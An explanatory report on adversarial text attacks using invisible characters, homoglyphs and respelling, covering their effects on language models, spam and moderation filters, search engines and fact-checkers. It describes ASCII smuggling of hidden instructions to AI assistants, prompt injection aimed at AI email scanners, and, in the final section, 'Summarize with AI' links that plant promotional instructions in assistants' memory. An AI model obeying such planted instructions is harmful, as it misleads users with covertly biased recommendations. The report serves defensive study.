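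Participants also judged 60.3% of the altered texts to be the work of a computer, but only 21.4% of the genuine ones. Among the texts they suspected, they picked out 45% of the altered words without knowing how many there were. The text became more suspicious and less clear as an attack replaced more words, so a larger budget makes a word-level attack easier to notice. In an example the researchers take from earlier work on fake news, the altered article evaded a detector but mentioned a "Donald Hobo".

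Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that existing attacks are impractical where people check the text. This is fair for the average output, but an attacker can generate many versions and send the one that reads best. Participants thought a person had written nearly 40% of the TextFooler texts, and a sender of bulk messages could accept that rate. The questionnaire also explained computer-altered text and asked participants to look for it, so people who skim their email may miss more. The survey covered only English reviews of up to 50 words, and the researchers say that longer texts, other tasks and other languages may give different results.

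Little of this carries over to invisible changes. The researchers left out character-level attacks because they considered misspellings too easy to detect. An invisible change leaves every visible word as it was, so the survey's main objection to text attacks, that they damage the message they are meant to deliver, doesn't apply.

The survey also does not prove that readers miss encoding changes. Boucher's team judged whether characters were invisible by their shapes in one widely distributed font, GNU Unifont. That is reasonable for characters with no shape, but a similar survey with the fonts people actually use would be more informative for homoglyphs.

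### Invisible characters and current language models

The models in these experiments are small and old by present standards. The clearest newer test of invisible characters is *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, by Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025). They wanted to stop candidates in online exams from pasting the questions into a language model, so they inserted invisible characters after every character in the text, including spaces and punctuation. They drew these at random from the 256 variation selectors. A 200-character question would gain 200 invisible characters, or 400 or 600 in the stronger versions.

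Zhuo's team used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, solved 94.4% of the unaltered problems, 88.5% with one invisible character after each visible one, and 70.6% with three. The models of 2021 had failed after a handful of changes. The gap is large enough to indicate real progress, although the tasks differ and Zhuo's team placed the characters in a fixed pattern instead of searching for the most damaging positions.

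Other models did much worse. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one invisible character per visible one, to 7.0% with two and to 2.2% with three. Llama 3 models failed almost completely. Within each family, larger models did better than smaller ones.

To separate the damage done by broken words from that done by added tokens, the team then fed the models clean text one letter at a time, which broke up the words without adding anything. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 fell from 95.6% on normal tokens to 93.0%, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama fell from 93.6% to 88.3%. Only the smallest models' scores dropped sharply. In large models, most of the damage now comes from the added tokens rather than the broken words.

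Accuracy depended heavily on the number and variety of these tokens. Qwen3 scored 67.1% when the researchers used the same invisible character throughout, but 2.2% when they mixed all 256. Long texts were also harder. In one test, the researchers put irrelevant background information before the problem. This made no difference to clean text, but with one invisible character per visible one, the longest version reduced accuracy from 57.5% to 22.3%. The emails and documents that companies give to language models are often much longer than a school mathematics problem, so a good score on short questions may overstate how well a model resists these attacks.

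Visible characters did even more harm than invisible ones. Inserting only asterisks after each letter lowered accuracy about as much as inserting the full mixture of invisible characters.

Without its reasoning mode, Qwen3 solved 43.4% of the problems that had one invisible character after each visible one. It solved 66.0% when the researchers instructed it to remove the noise first, and 78.8% when the instruction came with a worked example. The same instructions helped much less when there were two or three invisible characters. Removing the characters with an ordinary program before the text reaches the model would be simpler and more reliable than adding such an instruction to every request.

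How the models recover the text is not settled. When a model wrote out the cleaned problem, it produced whole words. The researchers had expected it to skip the noise and copy out one letter at a time, as a patient human reader would. They suspect that the network learns to give the noise little weight as it processes the text layer by layer. They found parts of the network that concentrated on the real letters, but call this a first attempt at an explanation.

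### When a model repairs the text from memory

A model that restores damaged text has to predict the original, and it tends to predict text it has processed before. Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, found this while trying to write homework questions that students couldn't answer by pasting them into ChatGPT. Replacing letters with homoglyphs had little effect. ChatGPT and Gemini answered a textbook question even after the researchers had changed so many of its characters, nearly all of them, that people found it hard to read.

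The original task was to prove that the product of a nonzero rational number and an irrational number is irrational. The researchers deleted the word "rational", which made the statement false, since √2 is a nonzero number and √2 times √2 is 2. The models put the word back and proved the familiar textbook version.

Alexander and colleagues used this tendency to design a better attack. They first changed a question from its textbook version, for instance by writing 7x in place of x. They then looked for a homoglyph of "7" that people could read easily but the models could not identify when asked. With this character in the question, ChatGPT dropped the number and gave a proof for x. They report that their method worked on all the homework questions they used.

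In this example the mistake is harmless, because 7x is rational whenever x is. A missing digit in an invoice or a dosage would matter more. Recent models have become good at restoring common words, which the rest of the sentence makes predictable. But numbers, names and unusual conditions are much harder to infer, and an attacker is likely to target them.

### Typing errors and other visible changes

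Ordinary typing errors still lower the accuracy of large commercial models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested models on reasoning questions containing errors of the kind people make by hitting a neighbouring key. At a severity of 0.1 on the study's scale, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With its reasoning mode on, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. The older GPT-4o fell from 87.8% to 79.8%. Adding filler words made almost no difference.

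The reasoning-mode result is surprising because Qwen3 handled invisible characters better with reasoning than without. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they used different models and different kinds of damage, but an operator can't assume that a model that reasons at length will be more robust. Larger models aren't a complete solution either. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, a model with 70 billion parameters still lost 13 percentage points on GSM8K when letters were swapped, though its answers to yes-or-no questions about a passage remained stable.

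Most tests use English, and results can be worse in other languages. Keyboard errors lowered one model's accuracy on Chinese mathematics problems by 30 percentage points. Korean writing groups the letters of each syllable into one block, so a single wrong key can turn the whole block into a different character. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) tested such errors on four language models. Accuracy fell steadily as the errors increased, and larger models were also affected.

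*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that models respond differently to realistic typing errors and to random ones, so a developer who tests only one kind may get a misleading result. Testing services now offer a range of changes. *perturber* (2026), for example, can add typing errors, homoglyphs, zero-width spaces and direction controls to a text. It also includes an unaltered version so that developers can measure the effect of the change itself.

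These studies measured the effect of typical or random errors and did not search for the worst possible ones. An attacker who tries hundreds of variants and keeps the most damaging should do more harm with the same number of changes.

There is less evidence on whether replaced words still mislead large language models. *Confidence Elicitation* shows that researchers have adapted the search to these models, including systems that return only a label. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which GPT models generally coped with changes in word order, while Llama models were more sensitive. It also reports that adding an unrelated sentence to a mathematics problem could sharply increase errors, although filler words are mostly harmless. The effect probably depends on whether the added words look like part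 of the problem.

Much of the research on word substitution still uses older kinds of model. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) tested a defence mainly on BERT and two even older types of network. Companies still use small classifiers to check every message or request quickly and with little computation, so results on BERT can apply to systems in daily use. The web-attack detector in *WADBERT* is a modified BERT. Its accuracy ranged from 63.23% to 83.92% under four black-box word-level attacks, of which TextFooler was the least successful. The researchers consider this reasonable robustness, but a detector that misjudges about 16% to 37% of altered requests would need other defences behind it.

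Homoglyphs also continue to mislead such classifiers. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of machine-written text built on RoBERTa, the same type of model that Boucher's team had attacked in 2021. The detector recognized every unaltered sample. When the researchers replaced 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, 13% of the samples escaped detection. That share rose to 32% when they replaced 10% of the characters and to 41% when they replaced 20%. Replacing more than 20% did not increase it further, so the detector still caught nearly three in five samples. The researchers did not choose the letters by their effect on the detector. A search like Boucher's, which tests each change against the model, might get more samples through.

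## Getting past email filters and content moderation

### A phishing campaign with invisible characters

On 3 September 2026, Microsoft described a phishing campaign that had sent up to 2.37 million emails a day with invisible characters inside words. It is the best-measured real case of an adversarial text attack on a filter. The emails offered business loans and lines of credit. Readers saw the word "funding", but the stored text had an invisible character between "fun" and "ding", so a filter searching for "funding" would miss it, and a classifier would receive unusual tokens.

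The character is one of the tag characters, invisible copies of the letters, digits and punctuation on a keyboard. Unicode's designers meant them for labelling the language of a text, but that use has largely died out. They became well known in 2025 through research on ASCII smuggling, in which attackers use them to write hidden instructions to an AI assistant. In the emails that Microsoft sampled, the sender used only the invisible counterpart of the space, and only to break up words.

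Microsoft's researchers found the campaign while looking for hidden instructions. Their search rule matched any email containing tag characters, except where those characters were part of flag emojis, which use them legitimately. At first, most matches came from email-security systems, mailbox providers and researchers forwarding or testing such messages. The rule matched about 21,000 emails on Sunday 8 February and more than 1.3 million on Monday. Mondays are normally busier than Sundays, but the rule had found nothing comparable the week before.

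The volume peaked at 2.37 million emails on 26 February. The emails almost stopped at weekends, which Microsoft considers typical of bulk-sending systems that run on a schedule. By late March the weekday volume had fallen by about 80%. It dropped sharply after 15 May, although some emails with tag characters still arrived in June.

These dates cover only the period in which the sender used tag characters. Microsoft linked the emails to a longer campaign that the security company Fortra had documented earlier, with lures about the US Small Business Administration. That campaign began without the characters and continued after the sender stopped using them.

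### How Microsoft identified the senders

Microsoft grouped the emails mainly by domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign. On 9 February it counted 148 domains with names made from a small financial vocabulary. The names of the 20 busiest combined 28 words, such as "capital", "boost" and "guardian". The busiest domain sent 30,442 emails that day, about 2% of the total, so blocking any one domain would have achieved little. Domains of this kind accounted for roughly 96% of the emails that matched the rule, and the rest came from unrelated senders.

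The emails were sent through ActiveCampaign, a platform businesses use for newsletters and advertising. About 98.5% had sender addresses in the platform's format. In two weeks that Microsoft examined more closely, about 92% came from a single block of 256 internet addresses. This helped the researchers connect the emails, but a filter couldn't block those addresses without also blocking newsletters from legitimate customers. The platform also replaces the links in each email with its own tracking links, so a filter that checked a link would find the address of an established company.

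ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that it had tested the technique on its own moderation system. It said that emails received the same verdicts with or without the invisible characters, and that the system treated heavy use of the characters as suspicious. If so, the characters did not deceive the platform. The company did not explain in its statement why its checks let so many of these emails through for three months.

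### Whether the characters helped

Microsoft reports that its email protection flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters. It used other signals, including sender and link reputation, checks on whether senders were genuine, and machine-learning classifiers. Microsoft Defender for Office 365 can also read text from an image of the email, where invisible characters have no effect.

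At most 1% of the emails therefore got past these layers. That is at most 23,700 of the 2.37 million emails on the peak day, 26 February, if the 99% rate Microsoft gives for the messages as a whole also held that day. The number that escaped every layer was probably lower, because a check for the tag characters themselves probably caught some of the remainder. However, some flagged messages may not have been blocked, since an email service can put them in the junk folder, where the recipient can still open them.

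Some of the 23,700 emails would have got through without the characters, so the total doesn't show how much the characters helped. To measure that, Microsoft would have had to compare them with otherwise identical emails that lacked the characters, and it published no such comparison.

The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* reports that the campaign failed. This is a fair description of the result against Microsoft's filter. But Microsoft did not publish how many recipients clicked on a link or lost money, and it acknowledges that other companies' filters may handle tag characters differently. Microsoft also sells the product whose success it describes, and the figures come from its own records.

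The sender kept using tag characters for three months, but this is weak evidence that they worked. Adding them to an email template takes almost no effort, so he had little reason to stop. They also made the campaign's emails easy to find and count, because tag characters are so rare in ordinary mail.

### Hidden padding

A sender can leave suspicious words undisguised and outweigh them with innocent ones. Suppose a simple filter adds one point for each suspicious word and subtracts a tenth of a point for each word typical of legitimate mail. An email with ten suspicious words scores 10, but adding 80 of these typical words from a newsletter reduces the score to 2. Spammers did this more than twenty years ago with words that recipients could see. Hiding the added words makes the email look more convincing, and the filter still counts them.

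Bertiger and Wescott, who work for the email-security company Sublime Security, described two emails containing hidden text in May 2026. One posed as a notice about renewing cloud storage. Its code contained, in letters of size zero, the small print of a real Adidas newsletter, including a list of shoes excluded from a discount. The sender had apparently chosen text that spam filters were known to accept. The other email posed as a health insurance announcement and contained a scene from a romance novel, in text almost the same colour as the background.

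Sublime's system caught both emails. It flagged the storage email because of its urgent wording, suspicious links and imitation of a known brand, among other signs, and the hidden text changed none of these. In the insurance email, the company's AI analyst identified the irrelevant story as an attempt to evade spam filters. But Bertiger and Wescott think that enough hidden text could change an AI system's verdict if the other signs were weak. Wescott told IT Brew, a technology news site, that the attackers were "seeing what they can get away with".

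Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, although the hidden text in their examples contains no instructions. Later, in June, their colleagues at Sublime, Scholten and Filar (2026), reported in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injection they saw in real emails was meant to get a harmless verdict from AI security tools. Much of what Sublime counts as prompt injection may therefore be an old spam technique in a new form.

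Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) reports that the security company had detected more than a million padded, retail-themed phishing emails since April. Cisco Talos, the network company Cisco's security research group, monitored hidden text in emails from March 2024 to July 2025 and found that attackers also used it to mislead the component that identifies an email's language. A filter that mistakes an English email for a French one may then apply the wrong rules to it. Dyer's *Creating Noise* (2026) describes 40 phishing emails from the records of another security company, KnowBe4, in which attackers had added characters, line breaks and legitimate links after the message.

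All these companies sell email protection, and they count the emails that their own products detected, so emails that got past them are usually missing from the count. Their reports are good evidence that attackers use padding, but not of how often it succeeds.

### Toxicity classifiers

Social networks and publishers use classifiers to find abusive comments, much as email services use them to find spam. Boucher and his colleagues attacked two of these classifiers in 2021. The first was an open-source model from IBM. They took 250 sentences that people had labelled toxic in a collection of Wikipedia comments and made up to five changes to each. Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions reduced the classifier's performance by up to 75%.

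The search took about 18 seconds per sentence, so a program could prepare about 200 comments an hour. It relied on the classifier's probabilities, which a website would not normally show to commenters, but the team's entailment attack had worked almost as well without them.

The team then tested 50 sentences on Perspective, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that rates how toxic a comment is. It was vulnerable too, but the sample was too small for a precise estimate. The weakness mattered because many websites relied on Perspective. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), it processed 500 million requests a day at its peak, and the New York Times and Vox Media used it in their comment sections.

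Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says there is now less demand for a separate tool of this kind. It stopped accepting new users in February and will not help existing users move to another service.

Nobody can now repeat the 2021 experiment on the same model. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers or a list of changes. When other researchers rescored a standard collection of texts with a later version, the ratings of around 10,000 texts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. A later version may have been more or less vulnerable to Boucher's changes to the text.

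Hartmann and colleagues also mention a weakness that attackers could exploit without special characters. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so an insult after that point would not have affected the score. Perspective's published documentation omitted this limit.

Like toxicity classifiers, detectors of AI-written text are vulnerable to altered characters.

### Coded spelling and current moderation models

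Platforms increasingly use large language models for moderation. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) notes that the difficult cases have also shifted from openly toxic language to hate speech that depends on hints, context or several languages. Many people who want to avoid moderation respell words in ways that other users can still read. The best recent evidence comes from Chinese, whose characters offer many ways to do this.

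For example, the Chinese character 加 ("add") combines 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"). A writer can type the two parts as separate characters, 力口, or replace them with similar-looking Japanese letters, カロ. Readers can see the change but still recognize the word.

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how such changes affect twelve recent language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model classified the original and altered versions of texts as hostile to a group, abusive towards a person, harmless, or too unclear to judge. With the altered versions, the share of harmful texts the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of harmless or unclear texts they wrongly classed as harmful rose by 4.7 points.

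These averages don't show how often a change in spelling changed the decision on an individual post. When a model had judged the original correctly, it judged the altered version correctly only 75.7% of the time. Overall accuracy fell by just 5 points, so many other decisions must have changed from wrong to right.

Altering the words that determined the label, such as an insult or the name of the group under attack, did more damage than altering the words around them, and altering both did the most. Characters from other scripts caused particular trouble when the models received the posts as text rather than images. Yet in 200 comparisons, annotators preferred the versions with these characters 148 times and those with split characters 20 times. Two annotators also identified the original character in over 99% of cases, even without a sentence around it.

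The results come from 176,916 pairs of decisions, but these came from testing 980 texts in many different ways. People also disagreed about what was harmful. Before discussing their differences, two annotators had an agreement score of 0.333, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues therefore put less weight on the models' accuracy than on whether a correct decision stayed correct after the change.

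In these tests, the researchers altered each text according to fixed rules, but a real user whose post is blocked can reword it and try again. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, simulated this behaviour. It started with 5,002 real posts that had escaped moderation until other users reported them. The posts included pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising. Their writers had used words that sound alike, split characters, inserted symbols and coded expressions.

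The researchers sorted the posts into 229 groups with similar content and methods of disguise. For each group, a language model rewrote the posts using a shared strategy. A rewrite counted as a success only if it passed the moderation model under test and the language model judged that a person would still recognize the harmful intent. The language model then examined the failures and proposed a new strategy, which the program kept only if it improved the overall result. This continued for twelve rounds.

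On average, 80.3% of the rewrites succeeded against seven leading models. They succeeded least often against GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about 73% each, and most often against the Chinese model GLM 5.1, at 88.8%. Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, with an average success rate of 62.5%, compared with 89.8% for gambling and fraud. This may be because a disguised insult still has to be insulting, while an advertisement for a betting site only has to tell people where to go.

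Smaller models, which are cheaper to run on every post, let through 91.2% of the rewrites. Jian and colleagues trained three of them further on real moderation data from platforms. The rewrites' success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% against one model and rose slightly against the other two. Training on old disguises apparently did little to help the models detect new ones.

The 80.3% figure depends on a language model's judgement of whether people would still recognize the harm. People who checked a sample of rewrites that had passed moderation agreed with 83.8% of the model's findings that the harm was still recognizable. The researchers say the model missed harm more often than it wrongly reported it, so they regard 80.3% as a lower bound. But their test had no penalty for failed attempts, whereas a platform can suspend an account after several blocked posts.

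The success rate is not directly comparable with the 6.1-point increase Wang and colleagues found, because the two teams used different texts and measures. But the difference suggests that testing with fixed alterations can make a moderation system look much safer than it is against a persistent user.

Researchers have documented visible respelling in thousands of real posts, but the confirmed uses of invisible characters against filters come from email. They include the phishing links that *Fall of Giants* dates to 2018, the sextortion messages of the same period and the campaign of 2026. Visible respelling may be more practical on social networks, because anyone can type it on a phone and a platform can't undo it with the kind of short program that removes invisible characters. Some uses of invisible characters on social networks may also have gone unnoticed. Alibaba's researchers used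 a language model to select posts with signs of deliberate rewriting, and it could have missed posts whose only changes were invisible.

### Incitement in a language the moderators do not speak

Invisible changes might be more useful against a platform that depends on machine translation. Boucher describes a scenario in which a government incites violence in a language the moderators don't speak, and notes that large social networks are already known to have trouble moderating such languages.

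A classifier would normally flag a harmful post, and a moderator who can't read its language would use a machine translation to decide whether to remove it. Invisible changes to the text could lower the classifier's score enough that no moderator reviews the post. If a user reports it anyway, the same changes may make the moderator's translation nonsensical or harmless, while people who read the language still see the original words. The changes could also keep the post out of ordinary search results, making it harder for investigators to find.

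Boucher's experiments support each step of this scenario separately, since he misled both toxicity classifiers and translation systems. But he tested them on different sentences, so he did not show that one altered post can deceive both. Changes chosen to mislead a classifier might leave the translation readable. A nonsensical translation could also make a moderator suspicious enough to ask someone who speaks the language. A fluent but wrong translation, as in the "paypal" example, is the greater danger.

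A government might be able to spread incitement without altering the text. Perspective covered 18 languages, as Hartmann and colleagues note, so websites that relied on it had no automatic score for most of the world's languages. Where a platform has neither a classifier nor moderators for a language, incitement can stay online until someone who understands the language complains. Invisible changes would matter most in languages for which the platform has automatic tools but few people to check the results.

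### Who is harmed

The Microsoft campaign targeted people looking for business finance, and Microsoft associates such lures with fraud and password theft. Abusive posts that a filter misses harm the people they attack. Hartmann and colleagues cite research linking online abuse to poorer mental health and to violence against marginalized groups. Online abuse can also drive members of these groups out of public discussion.

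The same groups suffer when a classifier mistakes harmless text for abuse. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues also cite studies in which classifiers labelled replies to hate speech as hateful and penalized people for using slurs their own communities had reclaimed. The extra false alarms in the Chinese tests are the same kind of error. A person who quotes a respelled insult to complain about it may have the complaint removed.

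## Distorting search results, fact-checking and AI recommendations

Attackers can also mislead search engines, fact-checking tools and AI assistants. These systems influence what people find when they check a claim themselves, whereas email filters and moderation systems control which messages reach them.

### Search results for a single spelling

A search engine looks up the words of each query in an index of the words on pages it has visited. If it compares words by code point, it treats a name containing a homoglyph or an invisible character as a different word from the normal spelling. Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023) describe in *Boosting Big Brother* how a disinformation campaign could exploit this.

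In one example, an attacker called Eve wants people to believe that an unproven drug is an effective treatment. She sets up several websites that praise the drug and alters its name in the same imperceptible way wherever it occurs. She submits the sites to the major search engines and waits until the engines have indexed them. Then she promotes the drug on social media under the altered name.

Alice, a reader, sees one of the posts and decides to check the claim. The drug's name is long, so she copies it into the search box, not knowing it has been altered. Eve's sites come up first because no others contain the altered name, and Alice concludes that most of the internet agrees with the post. People who type the name get the ordinary results and are unlikely to see Eve's sites, so a journalist looking for false claims about the drug could easily miss them.

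Eve doesn't need access to the search engine or even to know which one Alice uses. She also doesn't have to outrank established medical websites, because they don't compete in searches for the altered name.

### Disruption, hiding and surfacing

The researchers defined three measures of how well such an attack works. Disruption compares the results for an ordinary query x with those for its altered version x′. If S(x) is the set of pages that the engine returns for x, then

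disruption = 1 − |S(x) ∩ S(x′)| / |S(x)|

The vertical bars give the number of pages in a set, and S(x) ∩ S(x′) contains the pages that appear in both sets. If each query returns ten pages and two appear in both sets, disruption is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. A score of 0 means the altered query returned all the same pages, and 1 means it returned none of them. The formula doesn't measure the quality of the new pages, so the eight in this example could all be false or all be good.

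Hiding measures whether an ordinary query misses an altered page, scoring 1 if the page is absent from the first page of results and 0 if it is there. Surfacing measures whether an altered query finds a page with the same alteration, scoring 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging each score over many pages gives a percentage. Eve needs a high surfacing score to reach Alice and a high hiding score to keep everyone else from noticing her sites.

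### Google, Bing and Elasticsearch

The researchers took their test material from Simple Wikipedia, an edition in easy English that had 224,219 articles at the time. They picked 100 articles at random and published eight versions of each on their own website, the "Bad Search Wiki". They left one version unaltered and changed the text throughout the other seven, for instance by putting an invisible character between every two letters.

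The team spent a year trying to get Google to index the whole site, but some pages never appeared. Bing indexed even fewer, although the team set up a second copy of the site. An attacker would face the same obstacle, though search engines might accept a few original pages more readily than hundreds of near-copies of encyclopedia pages.

The table gives the average scores from Boucher's thesis.

| Change to the text | Google: hiding | Google: surfacing | Bing: hiding | Bing: surfacing |
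|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39% | 2% | 98% |
| Zero-width space | 100% | 45% | 100% | 87% |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 1% | 45% | 100% | 93% |
| Zero-width joiner | 2% | 34% | 100% | 73% |
| Homoglyphs | 100% | 97% | 100% | 71% |
| Reordering | 100% | 98% | 79% | 100% |
| Deletion with backspace | 100% | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Deletion with delete | 96% | 18% | 71% | 57% |

On Google, only homoglyphs and reorderings did both things Eve needs. Zero-width spaces hid the pages completely, but altered queries found those pages only slightly more often than ordinary queries found the unaltered ones. Google apparently ignored the joiner and non-joiner. Boucher suspects that it therefore treated pages containing them as duplicates of the unaltered page and displayed only one version, which would explain why even unaltered pages surfaced just 39% of the time. Bing seemed to have little or no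 protection against any of the changes, although its figures are less precise because it indexed fewer pages.

The third system was Elasticsearch, open-source software that organizations use to search their own websites and documents. The team ran it on their own computer, which let them index every version of every article. Ordinary queries found practically none of the altered pages. Altered queries found 99% of the pages with the matching change, except when the change was a zero-width space between every two letters, where they found none. Boucher infers that Elasticsearch ignores zero-width spaces in queries. But that explanation doesn't fit the results for another version, which had a random number of these spaces in the titles alone. Altered queries found 99% of those pages, and ordinary queries found none.

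### Altered queries on the open web

In the surfacing tests, Google and Bing searched only the researchers' own site, so the altered pages didn't have to compete with the rest of the web. The team therefore ran another experiment without this restriction. They took 100 yes-or-no questions from a standard collection, made one to nine changes at random positions in each, and compared the results with those for the original questions.

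With nine changes, disruption on Google was 99% for reorderings, 77% for homoglyphs and 68% for zero-width spaces, but only 2% for the zero-width joiner. On Bing it ranged from 61% to 98%. Three reorderings replaced about nine in ten of Google's results.

Wikipedia was the most frequent source among the pages that appeared only for altered questions, with 1,351 appearances, followed by the research network ResearchGate and the question-and-answer site Quora. Most of these replacement pages were not disinformation. Nobody had planted pages for these queries, and the researchers did not look for links to malicious campaigns.

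However, some pages with damaged text appeared repeatedly. One document whose letters were separated by spaces came up 121 times in Bing's results, for 74 different queries. A damaged PDF on a NASA website came up 80 times. The five most frequent of these pages all appeared for reordered queries, probably because the control characters made Bing break the words into fragments that matched the broken text. The pages were harmless, but they reached the first page of results because their text was damaged in a similar way to the query, and an attacker who plants pages is trying to produce the same effect.

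Boucher and colleagues released their paper in April 2023 and revised it that July. Before releasing it, they notified Google and Microsoft, which run the two commercial search engines, but the paper mentions no fixes. Neither company appears to have announced any change in response, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the tests. The scores therefore apply to the search engines of 2023, and it is unclear how well the attack would work today.

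### Chatbots, summaries and plagiarism checks

The team also tested Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, and Google's Bard, both of which could search the web. They entered the titles of their wiki articles with and without the alterations and compared the web sources that the chatbots cited. Disruption was 100% on both chatbots for reorderings, 93% on Bing and 100% on Bard for homoglyphs, and between 18% and 40% for the other changes. The wording of the answers also changed. The test measured only disruption, so it doesn't establish that an attacker could get a chatbot to cite the attacker's own pages.

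Current chatbots often restore the original letter, as Alexander and colleagues found with homework questions. A chatbot that restores the drug's name would presumably search for the normal spelling, and Eve's sites would lose their advantage unless she chose one of the look-alikes that the models still miss. But a chatbot might understand the altered name and still pass it unchanged to a search engine.

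Altered pages can also affect software that summarizes them. Boucher and Pajola's team took 500 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and altered every character. A program then made 20 variants of each altered article, undoing 250 of the changes at random in each variant. It kept the variant whose summary was least like the original summary, as long as their similarity was no more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and repeated the process until no variant met this limit. This left articles with fewer changes that still spoiled the summary. The articles also spoiled the summaries of two other models, with similarity below 0.2. Those models are smaller relatives of the first, so this is weak evidence that the method would work on unrelated ones.

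The similarity score, BLEU, also overstates the damage, since two accurate summaries in different words can score close to 0. In one of the paper's examples, the summary of the unaltered article said that the director Michelle MacLaren was leaving the film *Wonder Woman*. The summary of the altered article scored 0.01, yet it too said that she and the studio had parted ways. It left out the release date and added a detail about her plans for the film, but readers would still have learned the main news.

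The clearest result came from Grammarly's plagiarism checker, which searches for matching text elsewhere. The researchers submitted 50 quotations with every type of change except deletion, and the checker recognized none of them.

### Hiding evidence from automated fact-checkers

Automated fact-checkers also depend on search. The systems that *Fact-Saboteurs* attacked in 2022 take a claim, find relevant Wikipedia pages, select up to five sentences from them and decide whether those sentences support the claim, refute it or contain too little information. The researchers used FEVER, a collection of more than 185,000 claims that people wrote from Wikipedia and labelled with the correct verdict.

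The attack changed the evidence and left the claims alone. For each claim, the program made up to five imperceptible changes in each of the most relevant sentences. The main system's accuracy on true claims fell from 89.0% to between 38% and 40%, depending on the type of change. Its accuracy on false claims fell from 71.2% to about 50%. Most of the changed verdicts became "not enough information", so the attack made facts look unproven but seldom false.

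The attack did not require detailed knowledge of the system. When the attacker selected the sentences with a different, weaker search model, the system still got only 43.1% of the true claims right. Rewording the claims afterwards made little difference. Accuracy on true and false claims together fell to 45.0% when the program altered five sentences per claim, and to 53.7% even when it altered only one.

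But the attacker had to replace the original evidence. When the researchers added the altered sentences and left the originals in place, accuracy on true claims was 88.3%, almost the same as before the attack. An attacker would have to change the encyclopedia or newspaper article itself and any other source that contains the fact. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages, although other editors may undo the change. The study did not try this on the live site.

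False statements in plain text worked without this step. In another set of attacks, a language model rewrote relevant sentences to support a false claim, and the researchers added at most two of the rewritten sentences to the collection without removing anything. Accuracy on false claims fell from 71.2% to 51.2%, and to 38.4% when the program chose the most convincing versions. The same approach, with newly written sentences, also worked on claims that Wikipedia could neither support nor refute. Accuracy on these fell from 72.4% to 32.2%, mostly because the system classified them as true.

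The researchers suspect that the systems looked for any sentence that agreed with a claim and did not weigh it against the others. This made it hard to discredit a true claim with false evidence. In one test, they added three sentences saying that Columbia Pictures had released the film *Soul Food*. The system still accepted the correct claim that Fox 2000 Pictures had released it, because the one original sentence supported it. An attacker would therefore do better to spread a falsehood with openly false text and use imperceptible changes to obscure a truth.

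These systems were small BERT-era models that used Wikipedia as their only source. The researchers note that professional fact-checkers did most of their work by hand and used many sources. The study didn't test whether the attacks would mislead them or other users of such tools. A current language model that searches several websites would have more chances to find an unaltered copy of the evidence, but it might also find more planted falsehoods.

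### Instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons

AI assistants now answer many of the questions people used to ask search engines, and companies are trying to influence the assistants' recommendations. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that it found 50 different prompts with which 31 companies had tried to plant promotional instructions in assistants' memory. Its researchers had spent 60 days reviewing links to AI services in email traffic. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products.

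Many assistants can save facts and preferences, such as a user's job or preferred writing style, for use in later conversations. They also accept links that open a new conversation with a prompt filled in. The companies combined these two features in buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button sends the assistant a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves the instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten about the button.

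This concealment is crude, because the instruction is in ordinary letters and a careful user can find it in the link's address or the assistant's input box. Most assistants also let users view and delete what the assistant has saved. But few people inspect a link before clicking it, and someone who asked for a summary has little reason to expect another request.

All the companies Microsoft identified were real businesses, and many had professional-looking websites. Some probably considered the practice ordinary marketing. Microsoft traced it to free, ready-made tools that their makers advertised as a way to improve a website's standing with AI assistants. One of the more aggressive prompts was written to store a whole advertisement, including a list of product features.

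Microsoft's figures count attempts, and the company did not publish how many people clicked on the buttons, how often an assistant saved the instruction or whether any recommendation changed as a result. It says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its security software can record clicks on the buttons, and the report includes a query that customers can use to find them, so it may be possible to measure at least the number of clicks. The 60-day sample covered only links in emails, and would have missed buttons on websites that nobody had sent by email.

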